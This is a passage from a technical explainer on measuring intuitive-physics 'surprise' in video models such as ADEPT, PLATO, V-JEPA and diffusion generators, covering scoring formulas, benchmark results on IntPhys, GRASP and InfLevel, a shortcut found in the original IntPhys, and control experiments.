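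In ADEPT, a neural network finds the objects in each frame and describes them roughly. It treats screens as thin slabs and everything else as an ellipsoid with a size, position, velocity and rotation. The model then keeps many guesses about the scene, including objects that are out of sight, and weights each guess by how well it has fitted the frames so far (a method called particle filtering). A physics engine, similar to those in video games, moves every guess forward in time. The probability of the next observation is a weighted average over the guesses:

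$$p(o_t \mid o_{<t}) \approx \sum_m w_m\, p(o_t \mid s_m)$$

Here o_t is the observation at time t, o_{<t} stands for the earlier observations, s_m is one of the guesses and w_m is its weight. The surprise at time t is the surprisal, −log p(o_t | o_{<t}), and the video's score is its highest surprisal.

An ordinary physics engine would assign almost no probability to impossible events, and after one of them no guess would fit the scene. Smith and colleagues therefore allow objects to appear, disappear or change velocity for no reason, with a very low probability. Suppose that a ball is behind the screen in guesses with a total weight of 0.99 and has vanished in the rest, and that each guess assigns probability 0.9 to what it predicts and 0.001 to the alternative. If the screen lifts and the ball is there, the probability of that observation is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.89, and the surprisal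 is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). If the ball is gone, the probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01, and the surprisal is about 4.6.

Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on 1,512 videos of eight kinds, including two versions of the drawbridge. ADEPT gave the impossible video the higher surprise score in 79% of comparisons and did better than chance on all eight kinds. For three neural networks that did not represent objects separately, the figures were 47%, 57% and 63%. Sixty people also rated some of the videos, and ADEPT's accuracy was close to theirs for six of the eight kinds.

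One of ADEPT's failures shows how much its surprise score depends on how it compares predictions with observations. An object came to rest just beyond a wall that should have stopped it. ADEPT compared the predicted and observed positions by distance alone, ignoring the wall, so it treated the small gap between them as a slight perception error. Smith and colleagues wrote the physics into the model by hand, so its success isn't evidence that a network can learn physics from video.

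In a follow-up, *The fine structure of surprise in intuitive physics*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2020) asked another 60 people to press a key whenever something surprising happened. ADEPT's surprisal over time could predict when people pressed it. In the longer drawbridge video, more than half of the responses included at least two presses, typically one when the screen swung through the space where the object stood and one when the object reappeared. ADEPT's surprisal also peaks twice there, but taking the maximum keeps only the higher peak.

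PLATO, which Piloto and colleagues tested on their Physical Concepts videos, learns how objects move instead of using a physics engine. It represents a scene as eight object codes of 16 numbers each and learns to predict the codes for the next frame. Its surprise score is a sum of squared errors over all frames and objects:

$$\text{surprise} = \sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \left\|\Theta(z_k^{t+1}) - \Theta(\hat z_k^{t+1})\right\|^2$$

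The surprise score compares pixels, although training compared codes, so the decoder Θ first turns each code back into a picture. Most scenes contain fewer than eight objects, and the codes for the empty places are largely random. Comparing codes would add this randomness to the score. Comparing pixels avoids this because all the codes for empty places decode to the same blank picture. Large objects count for more than small ones in pixels, but this applies to both the possible and impossible videos in a set because they contain the same objects.

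PLATO classified 89% of the sets correctly for continuity, 73% for inertia, 72% for solidity, 68% for persistence and 66% for unchanging properties. A comparison model with one code for the whole scene scored about 70% on continuity and inertia and about 50% on the rest. This suggests that dividing a scene into objects helps a lot, at least with this amount of training. But PLATO's dataset included information that ordinary video doesn't, namely which pixels belonged to which object and which object was which from frame to frame.

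Piloto and colleagues also trained the part of PLATO that predicts movement on only 28 hours of video. PLATO's average accuracy was 75%, no worse than after training on the full 300,000 videos, although the part that encodes objects had still learned from all of them. Without further training, PLATO scored between 77% and 97% on three kinds of ADEPT videos, which contain new shapes such as rabbits and bowling pins.

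Dai and colleagues later extended PLATO for the X-VoE scenes, where a later frame may reveal a hidden cause. Their model first infers what was probably behind the wall. Its surprise score adds up how far this explanation departs from the visible frames and how far it departs from the learned dynamics. A far-fetched explanation therefore raises the score even if it fits every visible frame.

### When prediction error equals surprisal

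ADEPT produces a surprisal, while V-JEPA and PLATO produce a distance. The two kinds of score are equivalent if one treats the model's prediction as the centre of a particular probability distribution.

For V-JEPA's absolute differences, the distribution is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. Suppose each observed number z_i equals the predicted number ẑ_i plus random noise from this distribution, independently of the others and always with the same spread b. The probability density of the whole observation is then

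$$p(z \mid \hat z) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|z_i-\hat z_i|/b}$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p = D\log(2b) + \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|z_i-\hat z_i| = D\log(2b) + \frac{D}{b}\,S_t$$

The first term is constant and D/b is a fixed positive factor, so the surprisal increases linearly with V-JEPA's error. Ranking windows by either one gives the same order.

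For squared errors such as PLATO's, the same argument works with Gaussian noise (the bell curve) of variance σ²:

$$-\log p = \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(z_i-\hat z_i)^2$$

The equivalence also matters when choosing between the mean and the maximum. The surprisal of a whole video is the sum of the surprisals of its frames, each given the frames before it. The sum or mean of the errors thus corresponds roughly to how improbable the whole video is, and the maximum to how improbable its least probable moment is. The match is loose for V-JEPA because its windows overlap, and with a context of two frames, the same frame can be part of the prediction in seven different windows.

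The assumptions often fail, and then a larger error doesn't necessarily mean a less probable event. One problem is that the spread varies. Suppose the position of a tumbling object is hard to predict, with a spread of b = 0.5, and that of a resting object is easy, with b = 0.1. For a single number, the Laplace surprisal is log(2b) plus the error divided by b. An error of 0.5 for the tumbling object gives 0 + 1 = 1. An error of 0.3 for the resting object gives −1.6 + 3 = 1.4, so the smaller error is more surprising. V-JEPA's score doesn't account for differences in spread, which is another way to describe its trouble with single videos.

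The other problem is that a scene may have two quite different normal outcomes. If a ball drops onto the sharp edge of a wedge, it may roll to the left (position −1) or to the right (position +1). A model trained to minimise squared error that can give only one answer will predict the average, 0. Both normal outcomes then give an error of 1. If the ball impossibly sinks straight into the wedge, its position is 0 and so is the error. A model that gave each side a probability of one half would correctly rate the impossible outcome as more surprising. ADEPT can do this because it keeps many guesses at once.

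### Scoring video generators by denoising

Many video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from videos and can then produce a new video from pure noise. They don't output the probability of a given video, and computing it exactly is impractical. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's error in removing noise as a stand-in for that probability.

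They take a finished video x, compress it with the model's own encoder, and mix it with random noise ε:

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{a_\tau}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_\tau}\,\varepsilon$$

The number a_τ sets how much of the video survives at noise level τ. The model then estimates which part of the mixture is noise, and the researchers average its squared error over ten noise levels:

$$L(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{\tau,\varepsilon}\left\|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon(x_\tau,\tau)\right\|^2$$

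The model separates the noise from the video using what it has learned about how videos usually look, so its error should be larger for a video unlike its training videos. Both videos in a pair get the same noise so that neither is harder to denoise by chance.

Yuan and colleagues treat a lower error as equivalent to a higher probability, which is not quite mathematically justified. A suitably weighted version of the error is an upper bound on the surprisal, up to a constant, and the simple average only approximates that version. Even exact bounds can rank two videos in the wrong order. For example, videos with bounds of 10 and 11 might have surprisals of 9 and 8.

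The result for a model is its Plausibility Preference Error, the share of pairs in which the possible video has an error at least as large as the impossible one:

$$\text{PPE} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\; \mathbf{1}\!\left[L(x_{\text{possible}}) \ge L(x_{\text{impossible}})\right]$$

The term in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so the formula gives one minus pairwise accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%. Yuan and colleagues rendered videos of twelve scenarios, including colliding balls, a swinging pendulum, draped cloth, running water and moving shadows. In the impossible versions, a ball might bounce higher than the height it fell from, or a shadow might disappear.

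As of 2025, the best of the twelve generators were barely better than chance. Hunyuan T2V had an error of 43.6%, and Wan2.1-14B and CogVideoX1.5-5B each had 43.8%. AnimateDiff did worst, with 60.8%. Newer and larger models generally did better, although the smaller of two CogVideoX models slightly beat the larger (48.2% against 49.8%). Giving a model more frames usually helped, but rewording the text prompt made little difference.

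The results behind these averages are very uneven. For cloth waving in the wind, eight of the twelve models got more than three quarters of the pairs wrong. A model that knew nothing about cloth would get about half of them wrong, so something must have made the impossible videos easier. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion can be visually simpler, and in some of their impossible videos part of the cloth freezes. Their benchmark compares possible and impossible videos directly, without the sets of four that would cancel out a preference for simpler videos. When they ran the method on IntPhys, which has such sets, the ranking changed considerably. Hunyuan was still first, with an error of 30.5%, but AnimateDiff moved up to third out of nine, and Wan2.1-14B fell to chance.

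Some evidence suggests that the measure reflects physics. People rated the physical realism of videos generated by the same twelve models. The ranking from these ratings and the ranking from the measure had a Kendall correlation of 0.44, so they agreed on the order of about 72% of pairs of models. The error was almost unrelated to how attractive the generated videos looked (a correlation of −0.05). The method needs access to the model's noise estimates, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

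### Why raw scores can't be compared across models

All of these researchers judge models by how many comparisons each gets right, because different models' scores are in different units. V-JEPA's scores are differences between numbers in its own representation, PLATO's are squared differences between pixels, and LikePhys's are errors in estimated noise. Even two models of the same type may use different scales. Multiplying every number in a representation by ten would make every error ten times as large without changing which events the model predicts. A low average error isn't a good sign in itself either, since an encoder that gave every video the same representation would have no error.

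Piloto and colleagues also report a relative surprise, which divides the difference between the scores for the impossible and possible videos by the sum of the two scores. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change the relative surprise, but adding a constant error to every score does. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a relative surprise of 0.09. If another model makes an extra error of 1.0 on every video, perhaps because it also predicts textures, its scores are 1.6 and 1.5 and its relative surprise is 0.03.

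Surprisals from different video models are comparable only if the models assign probabilities to the same quantities in the same units. ADEPT assigns probabilities to the outlines of objects, whereas a model of pixels would assign them to pixel values. Units matter when the quantities are continuous. A model that records positions in centimetres instead of metres spreads the same probability over a hundred times as many units, which adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the surprisal of every coordinate.

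## How video models score

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA had a pairwise accuracy of 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. It had not been trained on any of the three benchmarks. The researchers concluded that a network can learn intuitive physics by predicting video in its own representation space, which they saw as challenging the theory that such knowledge has to be innate in infants or built into machines.

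Later work has cast doubt on the 98%. V-JEPA's successors score close to chance on IntPhys 2. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in the original IntPhys that lets a simple program get almost every pair right without using any physics.

### V-JEPA and untrained networks

A network can score above 50% without having learned anything. An untrained network's weights are random, but it still turns different pictures into different numbers. If the impossible videos in a benchmark contain more movement, for example, its error may be larger for them. Garrido and colleagues therefore also tested 20 untrained networks, which scored 51–52% on IntPhys but as much as 58% on some GRASP principles. GRASP's designers meant models to judge one video at a time, and some of its pairs seem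 to differ in ways unrelated to physics.

To get results for each principle, the researchers trained a somewhat smaller V-JEPA five times on HowTo100M, a large collection of online tutorial videos. The table shows the principles on which it did significantly better than the untrained networks.

| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | object permanence | 86% | 51% |
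| IntPhys | continuity | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | constant shape | 84% | 52% |
| GRASP | support | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP | gravity | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP | object permanence | 71% | 54% |
| GRASP | continuity | 65% | 55% |
| GRASP | inertia | 62% | 54% |
| InfLevel | object permanence (InfLevel calls it continuity) | 72% | 53% |

The model did not do significantly better on constant colour, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. Its 62% average on InfLevel therefore combines a fairly good result on one principle with near-chance results on the other two.

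Except on support, V-JEPA does best when the violation involves a single object, such as a ball that vanishes, and worst when objects interact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions are too rare in the training videos. InfLevel also requires memory. Whether a dropped object should fall through a cup depends on whether the cup has a bottom, and InfLevel shows this in an earlier clip that V-JEPA can't retain. When the researchers relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did that of the untrained networks, probably because an object that falls through a cup and bounces on the table is harder to predict than one that stays put.

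*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) gives another possible reason for the poor results on solidity. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when a ball stopped than when it fell, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. A score that depends only on the ball's path gets exactly half the pairs right in a set of four videos.

The GRASP and InfLevel figures are also best cases, since they use the most favourable context length for each principle. The 66% therefore measures how well V-JEPA's error can separate possible from impossible events when someone already knows which principle is being tested and has chosen the context length to suit it. A robot can't know whether the next event will involve permanence or inertia, so it would have to use one context length for everything. The untrained networks benefited from the same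 choice, which probably explains part of why they scored above 50%, especially on GRASP, where accuracy varies most with context length.

### Training data, masking and model size

Garrido and colleagues also trained other versions of V-JEPA to see what its IntPhys score depends on. The original training data combined three collections of video, and they trained on each one separately. Something-Something v2, short clips of simple actions such as throwing something, gave accuracy close to chance. Kinetics 710, which shows activities such as playing basketball, gave better results, and HowTo100M gave the best.

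HowTo100M is also the largest, with about 15 years of video against three months for the other two combined. To separate the effect of size from that of content, the researchers trained models on smaller and smaller samples of it while keeping computation fixed. The smallest sample was 128 hours, or 0.1% of the collection. The model trained on that sample went through the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it must have seen each clip about 2,000 times. Its accuracy was still above 70% on every IntPhys principle.

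They also tried keeping only a short section from the middle of every video. For the same total hours of video, this worked less well than keeping a few videos whole. Long stretches of movement may therefore matter more than a wide variety of scenes.

The exact training task made little difference to accuracy on IntPhys. Hiding small patches at random instead of large blocks lowered it by only about 5 points, although the same change lowers accuracy on action recognition tests by about 20 points. Garrido and colleagues took this as evidence that what matters is predicting representations, whatever part of the video is hidden.

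Larger models tended to do better, but a model with 115 million parameters (adjustable weights) still got more than 85% of pairs right. Size mattered more when the models judged videos one at a time. On that task, the second-largest V-JEPA had error rates of 40–42%, compared with 19–30% for the largest and 24–38% for people.

All of these comparisons used IntPhys, so they are only as informative as IntPhys itself.

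### Near chance on IntPhys 2

In June 2025, Bordes and colleagues tested four predictive models on IntPhys 2. One was Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that predicts compressed codes and decodes them into pictures.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
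| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Cosmos got its 85% on IntPhys when the researchers compared predicted and observed codes, but it scored at chance when they compared the decoded pixels. This fits the earlier results for VideoMAEv2 and is a cleaner comparison, because both scores come from the same model.

The main-set figures are again best cases, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models with about a dozen settings and reported the best result. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs in twelve independent attempts, its best score would average about 53.6%, so the scores of V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 are about what guessing would produce this way. Guessing is less likely to explain V-JEPA 2's 57.5%, and that model's score fell only slightly on the held-out set, where the researchers used the settings they had already chosen.

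Later tests of the same version of V-JEPA 2 gave lower scores. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) got 52% in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, and Villar-Corrales and colleagues got 53.8%. V-JEPA 2 is probably at most a few points better than chance on this benchmark.

Newer predictive models have not improved on this. As of November 2026, V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, scores 47.2%. Villar-Corrales and colleagues also tested two new types of model of their own. JEP-AV learns representations from video and sound together, and AVJ-WM, a world model, uses these representations to predict half a second at a time. Both score between 49% and 50%. All these results are within the range expected from guessing.

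Results for single principles can look better. In the 2025 tests, V-JEPA 2 was right on 75% of the continuity pairs with a moving camera. But there are only 68 such pairs, and this was the highest of many scores on small subsets. In the 2026 test, the same model was right on 59.2% of all the continuity pairs, which is not clearly different from chance for a subset of that size.

### A shortcut in the original IntPhys

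The finding by Villar-Corrales and colleagues suggests that scores dropped from 98% to 54% because the old test was much too easy, rather than because the new one is too hard. One of those colleagues, Emmanuel Dupoux, helped design the old test.

IntPhys rendered the two possible videos in each set separately, then spliced them to make the impossible ones. Each rendering has its own faint noise, which changes a pixel's brightness by one or two levels out of 255, too little for people to see. Where the two videos join, the noise changes across the whole picture. When a screen hides the event, this change comes seconds before the screen drops and reveals that something is wrong.

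Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a program to test how much this gives away. It finds the first frame where the two videos in a pair differ, then labels the video whose static background changes more at that frame as impossible. The program does not model objects or movement, yet it got 99.8% of the 6,480 pairs right.

The set of four doesn't remove this shortcut. The possible and impossible videos in a set contain the same frames overall, but only the impossible ones switch from one rendering to the other. The untrained networks scored close to 50%, so they didn't reveal the problem either. Apparently a network has to learn something from video before such a faint change affects its error. An untrained baseline can therefore reveal only some shortcuts.

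The researchers repaired the benchmark by copying pixels from each possible video into its impossible partner wherever the corresponding pixels were within three brightness levels of each other. This removed the change in noise but kept the impossible event. They then tested the models on the original and repaired versions, using separate development videos to choose the settings.

| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
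|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, smallest version tested | 70.3% | 58.4% | 52.6% |
| V-JEPA 2, middle version | 87.3% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, largest version | 64.3% | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| JEP-AV (larger version) | 98.4% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| AVJ-WM (larger version) | 99.4% | 70.8% | 49.0% |

Most of the models lost between 12 and 30 points on the repaired videos. The original V-JEPA wasn't tested on them, so nobody knows how much of its 98% came from the change in noise, but it was probably a lot. The same doubt applies to the experiments with training data, masking and model size. A network that scores high on IntPhys after training on 128 hours of video may only have become sensitive to faint changes in the picture. The comparison with people is also doubtful, because V-JEPA may have used a clue that people can't see.

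All the models in the table do better than chance on the repaired videos. They do best on continuity (64–84%), less well on permanence (58–72%), and worst on constant shape (52–64%). The middle version of V-JEPA 2 gets 83% on continuity but only 53% on shape, which suggests that it is better at predicting where an object will be than what it will look like.

The flaw doesn't affect GRASP or InfLevel. V-JEPA 2.1 gets 81% of InfLevel's continuity pairs right, and these are filmed scenes rather than computer graphics. But no model in the 2026 comparison does clearly better than chance on InfLevel's gravity or solidity tests.

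### Why IntPhys 2 is harder

For the middle version of V-JEPA 2, repairing IntPhys narrows the gap between the two benchmarks from about 33 points to 16, so the repaired flaws explain only about half of the gap.

Bordes and colleagues attribute the models' low scores mainly to short memory. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 did best with windows of 16 frames at 6 frames per second, which is less than three seconds, and many objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than that. The researchers note that such a short window makes most of the test impossible to pass.

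But giving a model a longer memory doesn't seem to be enough. Bordes and colleagues also spread V-JEPA's context over almost 200 frames of a simple scene, so that it included moments from before the ball was hidden. V-JEPA's error rose when the ball entered and sped up, but when the ball should have reappeared, the error was no higher for impossible videos than for possible ones.

AVJ-WM provides stronger evidence that short memory doesn't explain the low scores. It can use up to 64 seconds of video, while the videos in IntPhys 2 last about 10 seconds. To check that it uses this memory, Villar-Corrales and colleagues showed it eight seconds of a scene, then unrelated footage, then the original scene again. Even after 48 seconds of other footage, having seen the scene before made its predictions four seconds ahead more accurate by 8.4%. Yet it scores 49% on IntPhys 2, and a smaller version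 trained on 10-second windows does about as well there as one trained on 64-second windows. Some kind of memory failure remains possible, however, because remembering what a room looks like is easier than remembering that a small ball is behind a cup.

The moving camera is less likely to be the main reason for the low scores, because the models also score close to chance when the camera stays still. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 even score slightly better when it moves, but this doesn't show that movement helps, since the scenes for the two kinds of camera aren't quite the same.

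Realistic objects and busy backgrounds don't explain much either. V-JEPA 2 got 54% on the easy scenes and 59% on the hard ones. The easy set is small, so the difference may be due to chance, but if visual complexity were the main problem, the model should have done well on the easy scenes.

A model's representation may also lose the object before anything hides it. When Bordes and colleagues decoded Cosmos's codes for the context frames of one video, the ball disappeared from the reconstruction after a few frames, although it was still visible in the video. Once the representation no longer contains the ball, the model has no basis for predicting that it will reappear. They checked only one scene, so it is unclear how often this happens.

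Averaging the errors may also hide a model's reaction to the impossible event. Su and colleagues plotted the error over time for several versions of V-JEPA and found nearly identical curves for the possible and impossible videos in a pair, including pairs the models got right. Small random differences could decide the result for such pairs.

People get more than 90% of the videos right, and the best multimodal language models now get more than 70%, so the benchmark is not unreasonably hard. Punzo and colleagues found that some trained probes can tell possible from impossible videos using V-JEPA 2's representations. These representations therefore seem to contain at least some of the relevant information, even though it hardly affects the prediction error.

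### Whether more video would help

Internet videos are very different from what a baby sees. Films and tutorials have cuts and camera angles chosen by an editor, while a baby watches the same few rooms for months and can look again at anything interesting. Su and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by training V-JEPA on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They wore the cameras for about two hours a week while crawling, sitting or being carried around at home.

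The researchers then tested this model on IntPhys 2 alongside three others:

| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | more than 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | the same head-camera collection | 53% |
| V-JEPA, trained by Garrido and colleagues | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |

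V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 10,000 times as much video as the model trained on tutorials but did no better. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount or kind of visual data may not be enough for models to learn intuitive physics. *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, an abstract of the same study, stated more firmly that larger or more childlike datasets are insufficient for current architectures.

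All four scores are within the range that guessing would give, so the experiment doesn't show whether one kind of video is better than another. It does show that 472 hours of video from a child's point of view isn't enough for V-JEPA to pass this test. But a baby who is awake for 12 hours a day sees that much in less than six weeks, and infants first pass surprise tests at about three and a half months. The recordings also start at six months, so they miss the period when these first expectations develop.

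Longer training has modestly improved scores on easier tests. During training, AVJ-WM's accuracy on the repaired IntPhys rose from 67% to 71%, while its score on IntPhys 2 stayed near chance. By the end, the model had processed about 400,000 hours of video, counting repeats.

Su and colleagues suspect that the models lack information about movement and action, since children can compare what they do with what they then see. But adding another kind of data doesn't necessarily help. A small version of AVJ-WM trained with sound scored 66.0% on the repaired IntPhys, while one trained on video alone scored 68.2%.

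Measurements of movement may be more useful than sound. In *Time-JEPA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 on videos of driving, robots and people, and also trained it to estimate quantities such as a car's speed or the angle of a joint. The model received only video as input, and was trained to match its estimates to recorded measurements. The researchers report that this made the model more sensitive to physical anomalies when tested on GRASP.

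## Checking that the surprise comes from the impossible event

A good score can come from something other than the impossible event, as the shortcut in the original IntPhys showed. To find out what raises a model's error, a tester can change one thing at a time in the videos or scoring and check whether the result stays the same.

### Where the error is

Averaging the error over the whole picture can hide a small violation. Suppose a model divides each frame into 196 patches, and a ball that should be visible is missing from 4 of them. In those 4 patches, the error is 0.07 higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. In the other 192 it is 0.002 lower. The average difference is

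$$S = \frac{4 \times 0.07 - 192 \times 0.002}{196} \approx -0.0005$$

so the tester counts the pair as wrong, although the prediction was clearly worse exactly where the ball was missing. The other patches show the same background in both videos, but their errors can still differ, because the encoder draws on the whole picture when it represents each patch.

To see how often this matters, Xu and Cai located the violation in each pair. They found the first frame in which the relevant object looks different in the two videos, and from then on marked every patch where its outline differs. They then computed S over all the predicted patches (the whole-video score) and over the marked patches only (the local score). For one V-JEPA model and 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, the results were:

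| | Whole-video score right | Whole-video score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local score right | 47 | 24 |
| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 29%. In one of the 24 pairs where only the local score was correct, the local score was +0.069 and the whole-video score was −0.017. In one of the 19 pairs where only the whole-video score was correct, the local score was −0.032, so the model predicted the impossible event better at the place where it happened. Extra error elsewhere in the picture raised the whole-video score to +0.0007, and the pair counted as a success.

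These figures come from a weak model. Xu and Cai had completed only 10,000 of 83,250 training steps on BabyView, a collection of video from children's head cameras. The table implies an accuracy of 44% for the whole-video score and 47% for the local one, which is no better than guessing. Two nearly random results will often differ, and a better model might show less disagreement.

Agreement between the scores isn't evidence of understanding either. It was about 89% before any training, fell to 59% at step 12,000, and returned to 89% by the end, when accuracy on Physical Concepts was still close to 50%. The local score also kept growing on the pairs that both methods got right, but this doesn't necessarily show progress, because an average over correct pairs can grow while the number of correct pairs stays the same.

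Comparing accuracies for a particular principle is more useful. On continuity, the accuracy of a V-JEPA model trained on the SAYCam recordings fell from about 80% with the whole-video score to 54% with the local score. The accuracy of the original V-JEPA, trained on about two million ordinary videos, rose from 68% to 73%. Unlike the original V-JEPA, the SAYCam model seems to have succeeded mostly because of parts of the picture outside the object's outline. This isn't quite conclusive, since the outline may leave out relevant evidence such as the object's shadow.

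Local scoring also has a weakness. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had more error in the marked region in the possible video than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect that this is because the possible video has a moving object there, while the impossible one has an empty patch, which is easy to predict. They haven't tested this. They recommend reporting both scores.

Infant researchers have had the same problem. Xu and Cai cite an eye-tracking experiment by Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016) in which infants' sensitivity to unexpected events showed in where they looked but not in how long they looked in total.

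### Flipped and reversed videos

Even an error in the right place may have little to do with physics. When a ball teleports, it moves further between two frames than almost anything in ordinary video, so a model that had learned only how far things usually move between frames would give a high error at the right time and place.

Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, looked for changes that make a video impossible without making its movements unusual in this way. They mirrored videos from left to right, turned them upside down, and played them backwards. All three changes keep the statistics of the motion, but only mirroring always leaves the event possible. A ball that falls upwards is impossible, and so is a rolling ball that speeds up with nothing pushing it. They report opposite results for V-JEPA on two benchmarks:

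| Change | Is the event still possible? | V-JEPA surprised on GRASP? | V-JEPA surprised on IntPhys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored left to right | yes | no | yes |
| Turned upside down | no, if gravity or momentum matters | yes | no |
| Played backwards | no, if gravity or momentum matters | yes | no |

The GRASP results are what one would expect from a model that had learned about gravity and inertia, and the IntPhys results are the opposite. A model may be right not to react to some of the reversed IntPhys videos, because an object that glides across a stage at constant speed looks much the same backwards. But everyday physics doesn't depend on left and right, so the surprise at mirrored videos must come from something else, perhaps the layout or lighting of the stage.

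The good result on GRASP isn't conclusive either, because turning a video upside down also puts the floor at the top of the picture. A still scene turned upside down would be a useful control. Hu and colleagues describe ongoing work in a conference abstract that gives no numbers, so the size of these effects is unclear.

Reversal has a further ambiguity, which Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, tried to remove. A reversed video of a hammer shattering a vase is odd in two ways: the motion runs the wrong way, and the effect comes before its cause. A reversed video of a car cruising along a road is odd only in the first way. They therefore took 1,232 real videos and used a vision-language model to sort them by whether they show a cause and its effect. For 13 video generators, they measured how often the error in removing noise was higher for the reversed video than for the original.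 They call this share the Reverse Surprise Index (RSI), and compute

$$\text{CCI} = \text{RSI}_{\text{causal}} - \text{RSI}_{\text{non-causal}}$$

where CCI stands for Causality Cognition Index. A generator that preferred the forward version of 70% of the causal videos and 70% of the others would have a CCI of zero, which would suggest that it had learned which way things usually move and nothing more about causes.

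LTX-Video and Hunyuan-Video were among the best at telling forward from backward but did poorly on the CCI. The Wan and CogVideo families had the best CCI scores. Some generators slightly preferred the reversed videos. The subtraction probably doesn't isolate causality, because a shattering vase differs from a cruising car in many other ways, including how complicated the motion is.

A more gradual version of the test provides some evidence in V-JEPA 2's favor. *Temporal Reversal Asymmetry* compares the errors for forward and reversed videos in 380 physics simulations that lose energy at different rates. With no energy loss, the reversed video is just as possible as the original, and V-JEPA 2's two errors were almost equal. The gap was largest at intermediate rates, such as when a bounce returns half the speed, and smaller when the motion died out too quickly to be seen for long. Because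 the gap rose and fell with the visible evidence of energy loss, it is stronger evidence than a single difference would be, but it shows only that V-JEPA 2 has learned what slowing down looks like. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, tended to have more error on the forward videos.

### The falling sphere

Flips and reversals change the whole film. Hristov and colleagues instead kept an object's path the same and changed the setting, so that the path was possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

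In each scene, a simulated sphere falls towards a small platform. The platform is solid in half the scenes and has a gap under the sphere in the other half. The sphere either stops at the height of the platform or continues down to a second platform below.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Gap in the platform | impossible | possible |

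This set of four videos is like those in the benchmarks, but closely controlled. The researchers made 256 versions of it, varying the size, colour and starting position of the sphere and the position of the camera. Each video lasts four seconds. The largest V-JEPA 2 model received the first second, which is the same in a possible video and its impossible partner, and predicted the other three.

The model did very well on the gap, where its average error was 0.0069 higher for the impossible event (the sphere stopping) than for the possible one (the sphere falling). On the solid platform, its average error was 0.0067 lower for the impossible event, which was now the sphere falling. In both cases, the model had more error when the sphere stopped.

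The two differences can be split into an effect of the path and an effect of possibility. Let P be the extra error when the sphere stops, and V the extra error when the event is impossible. If these effects simply add up, then

$$S_{\text{gap}} = V + P \qquad S_{\text{solid}} = V - P$$

because the impossible event is a stop on the gap and a fall on the solid platform. Solving for both gives

$$V = \frac{0.0069 - 0.0067}{2} \approx 0.0001 \qquad P = \frac{0.0069 + 0.0067}{2} \approx 0.0068$$

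Based on the unrounded figures, stopping added nearly 80 times as much error as being impossible did. When the researchers shifted the colours of the whole video, V was slightly negative. This experiment suggests that the error depends on the path and hardly at all on whether the event is possible.

Hristov and colleagues don't explain why stopping is harder to predict. One possible reason is that the context ends about a quarter of a second before the sphere reaches the platform, so the sphere is still falling in the last context frame. A predictor that simply continued the movement would make a larger error whenever the sphere stopped.

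A tester would have reported that V-JEPA 2 expects unsupported objects to fall if they had used only the scenes with a gap, or that it expects solid objects to pass through each other if they had used only the scenes with a solid platform. An average over both settings would have been near zero and hidden both results, so it helps to report each setting separately as well as the overall accuracy.

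V-JEPA 2 may still have learned something about support despite this result. Trained probes in the same paper recovered a little information about whether events were possible from its representations of other videos. The settings also differ in their shadows and in what the platform hides, because the gap changes both. The experiment covers only one kind of event in one simulator, with a small range of cameras, colours and lighting.

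### Still frames and changed colours

A model's error may be high even when nothing happens in a video. Hristov and colleagues cut 192 videos from Physion++, a benchmark of simulated interactions such as collisions and toppling dominoes, into 5,177 windows of 16 frames. They made three frozen versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame 16 times. Nothing happens in a frozen version, so one might expect the error to be low.

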